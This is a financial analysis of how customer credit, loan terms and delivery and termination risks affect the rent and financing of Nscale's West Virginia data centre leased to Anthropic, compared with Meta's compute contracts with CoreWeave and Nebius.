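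Lenders also lend less against a customer with weaker credit. One of CoreWeave's older agreements finances 90 percent of the equipment for one class of contract and 75 percent for the next. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the press has identified the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI is a close comparison for Anthropic because it also develops AI models and has made very large computing commitments.

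The rates on the Meta loans are much closer to Meta's borrowing costs than to CoreWeave's. In November, Meta sold five-year notes at 5.85 percent, while CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9 percent. The rate on the December loan is higher than Meta's by only about an eighth of the difference between those two rates. Lenders charge somewhat more than Meta's own rate partly because Meta pays only for services it receives, so the lenders still depend on CoreWeave to deliver them.

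The collateral also lowers the rate. Even with weaker customers, CoreWeave paid only about 8 percent on secured debt in May, far below the current yield on its unsecured notes. Part of that gap exists because investors have become more worried about CoreWeave since May. Insurance against a CoreWeave default now costs more than twice as much as it did in June.

There is less information about Nebius. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* puts Nebius's loan margin at 2.5 points over SOFR. If that loan depends on Nebius's contracts with Meta or Microsoft, the margin fits the pattern of CoreWeave's Meta loans well.

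The length of the contract matters too. In August, CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion for about five years against contracts that average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). Those lenders have to count on CoreWeave finding new customers. A lender to Nscale could avoid that risk by asking for full repayment within Anthropic's six-year contract.

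### Meta's ability to pay

Meta has one of the strongest credit ratings of any large company, but its finances weakened during 2026. S&P rates it AA-, the fourth-highest grade, and changed its outlook from stable to negative in October, according to IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026). A negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating within two years. A one-step downgrade would still leave Meta well within investment grade.

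S&P's main concern is how much Meta spends on AI. It expects Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Keeps Meta’s AA- Rating but Turns Outlook Negative* (2026).

Meta is borrowing to cover part of the bill. It had $83.67 billion of debt at the end of September, including $25 billion from a bond sale in April, and raised another $15 billion in November, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). It also sold €9 billion of bonds in Europe that month and pays about €479 million a year in interest on them, according to Rijo's *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (2026).

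Lenders now charge Meta more than they did in the spring. Its longest dollar bond in November paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government debt, up nearly 0.9 points from the equivalent bond in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026). The margin on CoreWeave's Meta loans rose a similar 0.75 points between March and December. This suggests that CoreWeave's lenders watch Meta's credit closely, although general worries about AI spending could have raised both.

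None of this makes Meta likely to miss its payments to Nebius or CoreWeave. The two 2026 contracts cost Meta about $6 billion a year, less than 3 percent of what S&P expects it to invest in 2027. Moody's expects Meta to hold more cash than debt. Because Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, it could keep paying for computers even if its AI products disappointed.

### Anthropic's ability to pay

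*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus shows revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300 percent from a year earlier. Of that, $11.6 billion came in the second quarter, about two and a half times the first quarter's revenue. After $5.6 billion of computing costs, Anthropic had $6.0 billion left that quarter for staff, sales and other expenses. The payments to Nscale of $7.4 billion a year equal only 16 percent of revenue at the second-quarter pace, so Anthropic would have an easier time making them than its short history suggests.

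Anthropic also has strong reasons to pay. It needs computing to serve its customers, so losing a supplier could cost it revenue. Anthropic states in its prospectus that it has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, and selling shares would give it more cash. Its chip suppliers also seem willing to take the risk. Forlini reports potential financing for Anthropic's computing plans of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. But these companies profit from selling to Anthropic, so they may accept risks that an ordinary lender would refuse.

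The case against Anthropic's credit is based on its other commitments, including the $321 billion of leases that had not begun as of June. Kahn puts total commitments at as much as $750 billion, and the later figure of $900.9 billion includes payments until 2045.

Spread evenly until 2045, $900.9 billion is about $47 billion a year, roughly equal to Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. To keep earning two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing, Anthropic would need about $95 billion a year, or twice that pace. This is plausible for a company that grew so much in a single quarter. But many of the contracts last only a few years, so the bills will be well above average early on. SpaceX alone could receive up to $120.5 billion by 2029, according to Forlini, although Anthropic can leave at least one of its SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice.

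Anthropic's customers have made much smaller commitments. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, less than it took in during the second quarter. It now offers discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which should make its income more predictable.

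Cutting research would give Anthropic only limited relief in a downturn. It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of the year, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. It could move chips from research to paying customers, but that would only help if customers wanted the extra capacity, and Anthropic would still owe rent on all the capacity it had committed to.

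Anthropic is most likely to struggle when demand for AI falls, which is also when Nscale would find it hardest to rent the chips to someone else. Meta is less likely to struggle at such a time because it has advertising income. A lender would therefore probably want a higher rate from Nscale on the Anthropic contract than from CoreWeave on a Meta contract, even if both customers currently had plenty of cash.

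### Financing Anthropic's building

No public terms seem to exist for any loan secured on an Anthropic contract. Nscale said in its filings that it had not yet raised the money to build or equip the first building (Dina 2026, *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’*). Nscale's interest rate therefore has to be estimated from CoreWeave's loans. Adding the 2.25-point difference between customers to the 7.4 percent on the December loan gives about 9.65 percent.

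Nscale probably can't borrow the full $30 billion or more it still needs. At a 75 percent margin, it would keep about $5.6 billion a year from Anthropic's rent. If lenders required that income to be 1.4 times the loan payments, as in CoreWeave's older loans, Nscale could pay them $4.0 billion a year. Over six years at 9.65 percent interest, that would repay a loan of about $17.5 billion. If lenders instead offered a loan worth 45 percent of the contract's value, as in CoreWeave's March deal, Nscale could borrow about $20 billion.

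Nvidia may help fill the gap. In late October, it was discussing a residual value guarantee for billions of dollars of debt on the West Virginia building, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider's $45 Billion Anthropic Project*. If Nscale fell behind on construction payments, Nvidia would temporarily take charge of the site and help sell it and rent it out again, Dina reports.

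In *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商*, 龙 estimates that the guarantee would probably exceed $5 billion, assuming a building cost of $12 billion per gigawatt, or about $5.5 billion for 460 megawatts. With Nvidia's support, Nscale could borrow that money at an investment-grade rate. The loan could also last longer than Anthropic's contract, because the building should still be useful afterwards.

The guarantee would not cover the chips or Anthropic's rent. Lenders for the chips, which cost far more than the building, would still depend on Anthropic. Even with loans of $17.5 billion against the contract and $5.5 billion against the building, Nscale would need another $7 billion from shareholders or other lenders. That is more than twice the roughly $3 billion it arranged in September in debt that can turn into shares.

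Nvidia has good reason to help because its chips would fill the building. It has provided about $170 billion in credit support and investments to neoclouds and other large customers, according to 龙, and it supplied $2 billion of Nscale's convertible financing. But the guarantee was unsigned at the end of October, and Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive two weeks later. Dina reports that venture investors and founders expect Nvidia to make fewer deals now.

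A customer can also make up for weak credit by paying early. CoreWeave said customers had prepaid on 70 percent of its deals in 2026, in some cases for the whole contract. It expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months. If Anthropic paid Nscale a tenth of the contract in advance, Nscale would have to raise about $4.5 billion less, but Anthropic would take on more of the risk that Nscale fails to deliver.

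### From the interest rate to the rent

Rearranging the formula for Nscale's return gives the yearly payment on a six-year, $30 billion loan at an interest rate r:

$30 billion × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)⁻⁶]

Dividing by 460 megawatts gives the part of the rent that pays for the financing, before any running costs.

| Basis for the rate | Interest rate | Yearly payment | Per megawatt-year |
|---|---|---|---|
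| Meta-backed loan, March 2026 | 5.9% | $6.1 billion | $13.2 million |
| Meta-backed loan, December 2026 | 7.4% | $6.4 billion | $13.9 million |
| Weaker customer, December 2026 (estimated) | 9.65% | $6.8 billion | $14.8 million |
| CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032 | 16% | $8.1 billion | $17.7 million |

With a customer whose credit was weaker than Meta's, Nscale would have to pay about $0.45 billion more a year, or $1.0 million per megawatt, which is 6 percent of Anthropic's price. If the project cost $24 billion, the difference would be about $0.8 million per megawatt.

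The last row shows why Nscale needs lenders who will rely on the contract. At 16 percent, the payments would be more than Anthropic's entire rent, even before Nscale paid for electricity or repairs.

The $1.0 million difference does not account for lenders financing a smaller share of the cost for Anthropic than for Meta. Suppose they finance 90 percent for Meta and 75 percent for Anthropic, as they reportedly did for Microsoft and OpenAI respectively. If shareholders want a return of 15 to 20 percent on the rest, the difference rises to between $1.2 million and $1.6 million per megawatt-year.

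The difference could be higher still if lenders have become more cautious about weaker customers since May. If the interest rate gap doubled to 4.5 points, the difference would be about $2.0 million on a fully borrowed project. Nvidia's guarantee would reduce it slightly. If the guarantee cut the rate by 2.25 points on $5.5 billion, it would save at most about $0.3 million per megawatt-year, minus whatever Nvidia charged for it.

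Anthropic may not be paying exactly this difference. Nscale agreed to the rent before it had a loan, so it had to guess what its lenders would charge. Each extra percentage point of interest adds about $0.4 million per megawatt-year, which Nscale's shareholders bear unless the contract lets Nscale pass it on. The rise in rates on Meta-backed loans between March and December would add about $0.6 million, so the date of the loan affects the cost more than half as much as the choice of customer does.

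Credit could still explain a good part of the price difference between Anthropic and Nscale's other customers, mainly Microsoft. About $2 million per megawatt-year of the difference remains after adjusting for timing, power and other terms using the middle estimates. If lenders treat Microsoft much like Meta, a credit cost of $1.0 million to $1.6 million per megawatt-year would explain half to four fifths of that.

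The same cost roughly equals the gap between Anthropic's price and the $15 million estimated for Meta's contract with Nebius. It would explain only a third to a half of the $3.3 million gap between Anthropic's price and the estimate for Meta's contract with CoreWeave. Anthropic's later signing date and newer chips could account for the rest.

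## What happens if the supplier is late or the customer leaves

Anthropic owes no rent until Nscale delivers, so lenders can't rely on that rent before then. Lending against the contract is therefore much riskier now, while the building is unfinished, than it will be once the machines are running.

### When Anthropic has to pay and when it can leave

李 reports from the prospectus that Anthropic can end the contract if Nscale misses its deadlines for having parts of the project ready, or later fails to keep the machines available. Under at least one of the four agreements, Anthropic pays for a block of capacity only after accepting it.

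Anthropic may be able to leave without owing anything if Nscale delivers late, even if Nscale's own suppliers cause the delay, according to ServerNews. Nscale therefore appears to carry the risk that Nvidia ships late, whereas many commercial contracts excuse a supplier for events outside its control. Nscale has little power to prevent such a delay. Nvidia has no duty to give Nscale priority for its chips, even though it owns shares in Nscale, Dina reports.

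Anthropic can also terminate if Nscale fails to raise the money, according to 东方财富网, so it might be able to leave well before the planned opening. The companies don't appear to have published the milestone dates or how long Nscale would have to fix a problem. If that grace period is a month, a modest delay puts the whole contract at risk, but if it is a year, Anthropic may have to wait.

Meta's terms with CoreWeave look similar, since Meta's payments also depend on delivery and availability. The disclosed remedy if Nebius is late is milder, and gives Meta a discount on its monthly fee. A 10 percent discount for a year would cost Nebius about $240 million, while losing the contract would cost it up to $12 billion. Meta may well also have a right to terminate after a long delay, since large customers usually ask for one.

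### Whether Nscale can raise the money

Nscale had no binding promise to finance Anthropic's building in September, and it still had no signed agreement in mid-November. It told investors it had talked to possible lenders and expected to get the money in time.

Nscale's debt rose from $78.9 million at the end of 2025 to $137.4 million in June 2026 and $5.5 billion at the end of September, according to Dina. In the first nine months of 2026, the company lost $1.69 billion on revenue of $307.5 million. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves about $167 million of revenue and $670 million of losses for the third quarter. Revenue that quarter was higher than in the whole first half, but Nscale still lost about four dollars for every dollar of revenue.

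Nscale previously said it had enough money for at least twelve months. In November it told investors it would need more in 2027, and its chief operating officer, Justin Osofsky, has slowed hiring until the share sale, 东方财富网 reports.

Nscale has raised nearly $9 billion, which is a lot for such a young company but less than a third of the $30 billion it needs for Anthropic's building. It raised much of that money for other sites. Aker led a $1.1 billion round in September 2025, with Nvidia, Dell, Nokia and Fidelity among the other investors, and a $2 billion round in March 2026 valued Nscale at $14.6 billion, according to Sacra's *Nscale*. Nscale also raised $433 million between those rounds and signed a $1.4 billion loan secured on chips for projects in Europe (Nscale). The rest of the total is the $790 million for Norway and September's convertible debt of more than $3 billion.

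The share sale that was supposed to help has been delayed. Nscale filed in September to list on the New York Stock Exchange, but by November 10 executives were considering a delay, according to Reuters' *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (2026). By early December the most likely date was March 2027, though it could still change. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年 拟至少筹集300亿美元支持数据中心建设* (2026) attributes the delay to weaker investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems in Britain and Norway.

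The likely valuation has also fallen. Nscale's managers hoped for more than $30 billion, but investors suggested $16 billion to $19 billion. If Nscale has to raise $7 billion from shareholders, roughly the amount that loans against the contract and the building wouldn't cover, the new shareholders would own 19 percent of the company at a valuation of $30 billion before the new money, or 29 percent at $17.5 billion. Existing shareholders would dislike that but could accept it. The bigger problem is timing, because the first chips are due in late 2027 and Nscale has to pay for most of them before any rent comes in. A listing would also make it easier to borrow, so a further delay could hold up the loans too.

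### Whether Nscale can build fast enough

Nscale had about 50,000 chips running by mid-November, out of the 461,000 it has running or under contract. Two and a half months earlier it had 25,000, at five sites totaling 55 megawatts, ServerNews reports. If the new chips draw about as much power as the old ones, Nscale now runs roughly 110 megawatts, about a quarter the capacity of Anthropic's building.

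At 10,000 chips a month, Nscale would need about 15 months to install the roughly 147,000 chips that should fit in the building. If the first chips came online in late 2027, the last would come online in early 2029. Nscale could probably install them faster in one large building full of identical racks than at several smaller sites, but it also has more than 260,000 chips to install for other customers.

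A neocloud can work much faster. CoreWeave added about 1.1 gigawatts of active power in the year to September 2026, or more than 90 megawatts a month. At that rate, 460 megawatts would take five months. But CoreWeave had far more experience by then, and it rents many of its buildings from other companies.

In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer had fallen behind on a data center. The customer agreed to a later schedule, and CoreWeave said it kept the full value of the contract. This is probably the best precedent for a delay at Monarch, since Anthropic also badly needs computing power.

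Nebius delivered everything in its first Meta contract within about three months, but at its average price of $12 million per megawatt-year, that contract covers only about 50 megawatts. A year later, Nebius also reported data center delays. Since both companies have had delays, one at Monarch is quite likely. The schedule there is also tight because Nscale has to build a power plant before it can switch anything on, and it expects the campus to supply up to 2 gigawatts by the first half of 2028, according to 东方财富网.

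### The customers who have already left

OpenAI was the first of several customers to drop out of Nscale projects. Aker and Nscale had planned a Norwegian data center with OpenAI as the anchor customer, the large customer whose rent makes a project possible to finance, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI withdrew from its plans with Nscale in Norway and Britain. Microsoft took over the Norwegian project, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in Britain, 李 reports.

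In the summer, before Anthropic signed, Microsoft dropped its West Virginia plan after a review of its data centers, and Google turned down the same capacity after reviewing its spending plans, according to a Semafor report cited by TechFeed.

By contrast, when Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's planned data centre in Loughton, near London, it left a gap that Nscale hasn't named a customer to fill. Microsoft was the only publicly announced customer for the site (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center*). Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*). It had planned to open the site in 2027, but in July 2026 it was still waiting for a 90-megawatt grid connection and was discussing on-site power with Bloom Energy, a Californian company (Pratty, 2026, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre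 hit by grid delays*).

Demand was strong in the spring and summer of 2026. Nscale found another customer in Norway, and in West Virginia it found one within months, at a higher price per megawatt than Microsoft pays at other sites. Judging by the Loughton site, customers want capacity they can use soon, and a site without power is hard to fill even when computing is scarce.

However, these replacements are weaker evidence of what would happen if Anthropic left. Microsoft's letter of intent wasn't a binding contract, so Nscale lost a potential customer but no rent. Anthropic also took only a third of the 1.35 gigawatts that Microsoft had considered. And Nscale keeps drawing on the same few companies, with Microsoft replacing OpenAI in one place and Anthropic replacing Microsoft in another. Perhaps half a dozen companies in the world can rent hundreds of megawatts at once, and several of them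 have already turned Nscale down somewhere.

There has also been less evidence of strong demand since the summer. Anthropic and Nscale's 60-day period for negotiating over the second building ended on November 28, and neither company appears to have announced a contract. They may have extended the talks.

### If delivery slips by a year

Suppose Nscale delivers the whole building a year late and Anthropic decides to wait. If all four agreements require acceptance before payment, Anthropic owes no rent that year instead of $7.4 billion. But its six years of service also start later, so it still pays up to $44.6 billion in total.

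Anthropic loses 460 megawatt-years of computing at the time it planned to use them. Renting the same amount elsewhere at $20 million to $25 million per megawatt-year, the price of Nebius's contracts from the second quarter of 2026, would cost $9.2 billion to $11.5 billion. That is $1.8 billion to $4.1 billion more than Nscale's rent. The cost could be higher, because those contracts were small and few suppliers have hundreds of megawatts free at short notice.

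If Anthropic couldn't find a replacement, it might lose revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in about $2.07 for each dollar it spent on computing. At that ratio, $7.4 billion of computing would bring in $15.4 billion, so Anthropic would be $8.0 billion worse off after subtracting the rent it wouldn't have to pay. This is close to an upper limit, because Anthropic could move chips from research to customers. The delay would then mostly slow its research, and that loss is harder to put in dollars.

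Anthropic would also pay the original rent for chips a year closer to being out of date. If Vera Rubin capacity is worth $7.4 billion in the first year and 10 percent less each year after, six years of it from late 2027 are worth about $34.8 billion. A six-year term starting a year later is worth $31.4 billion. Anthropic could reasonably ask for a discount of about $3.5 billion, or for newer chips.

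The cost to Nscale depends on when the delay happens. If the building is late but Nscale hasn't bought the chips yet, it has about $8 billion tied up, and a year's delay costs it about $0.8 billion at the estimated interest rate of 9.65 percent. If the chips are installed but the power plant isn't ready, it has $30 billion tied up, and a year's delay costs it $2.9 billion. That delay lowers its return over the six years from 3.2 percent to 2.5 percent, assuming the assets are worth nothing at the end. For a building that cost $24 billion, the return falls from 10.4 percent to 7.9 percent.

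All of this assumes that Anthropic waits. Its right to terminate is worth most if rents have fallen in the meantime. If other suppliers were charging 10 percent less by late 2028, Anthropic could save about $4.5 billion over six years by leaving, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower rent with Nscale. If rents had risen, it would almost certainly stay. So a delay is most likely to lose Nscale its customer when rents have fallen, which is also when the building would be hardest to fill.

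### If Anthropic leaves after three years

Now suppose that Nscale delivers on time but Anthropic stops paying after three years, when rents for the same machines have fallen by 40 percent. Anthropic would have paid half of the $44.6 billion. If Nscale immediately finds another customer for the whole building, its loss of revenue over the remaining three years is:

$22.3 billion × 40% ≈ $8.9 billion

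Nscale might take a while to find a new customer, and would lose about $0.4 billion in revenue each month without one. The table shows the lost revenue for different rents and delays.

| Fall in rents | New customer at once | Building empty for six months | Building empty for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $4.5 billion | $7.4 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 40 percent | $8.9 billion | $11.2 billion | $13.4 billion |
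| 60 percent | $13.4 billion | $14.9 billion | $16.4 billion |

A 40 percent fall in three years is plausible. Public hourly rates for Nvidia's H100 chips fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025, although CoreWeave rented out one batch again at nearly the original price.

Nscale's income after running costs would fall by a larger percentage than the rent it collects, because it would still have to pay for power, repairs and staff. At a 75 percent margin, those costs are about $1.9 billion a year. If the rent were 40 percent lower, at $4.5 billion a year, Nscale would keep $2.6 billion instead of $5.6 billion. Over six years, it would collect about $24.5 billion after running costs, well short of the $30 billion it would have spent. The building and power plant might still be worth enough to make up the difference, but Nscale would earn almost no return.

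Nscale would also struggle to repay its lenders. Payments on a six-year loan of $17.5 billion are an estimated $4.0 billion a year, and about $10 billion would still be outstanding when Anthropic left. Nscale would then be $1.4 billion short each year. If the lenders let it pay what it could, it would need about five years to repay them instead of three, and the chips would be eight years old by then. Nscale could make the full payments only if rents fell by no more than about 21 percent.

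Nscale describes its contracts as take-or-pay, so if Anthropic left for cheaper computing, Nscale could sue for the money it lost. The exception is if Anthropic left because Nscale had failed to keep the machines available. The most likely reason for Anthropic to stop paying is that it has run out of money. Nscale would then have to claim its loss alongside other creditors. If they recovered 40 cents on the dollar, Nscale would get back about $3.6 billion of the $8.9 billion.

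The contract's legal form could matter at that point, because US bankruptcy law limits what a landlord can claim for the rest of a property lease. With three years left, the limit would be about one year's rent, or $7.4 billion. It shouldn't apply if a court treats the contract as a computing service.

The same case is less severe for Meta's suppliers. The table assumes that Meta also stops paying after three years, that rents have fallen 40 percent, and that the supplier finds a new customer at once. It leaves out Meta's purchase backstop.

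| Contract | Rent still to come after three years | Lost revenue | Compared with the supplier's yearly revenue in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Nscale | $22.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 13 times |
| Meta and CoreWeave | $9.8 billion (estimated) | $3.9 billion | 0.3 times |
| Meta and Nebius | $4.8 billion | $1.9 billion | 0.2 times |

The last column somewhat overstates Nscale's exposure, because Nscale should be much larger by the time Anthropic has paid for three years. If Nscale reached the $18.1 billion of yearly revenue in its illustration for investors, the loss would equal about half a year's revenue. But $7.4 billion of that revenue is rent from Anthropic.
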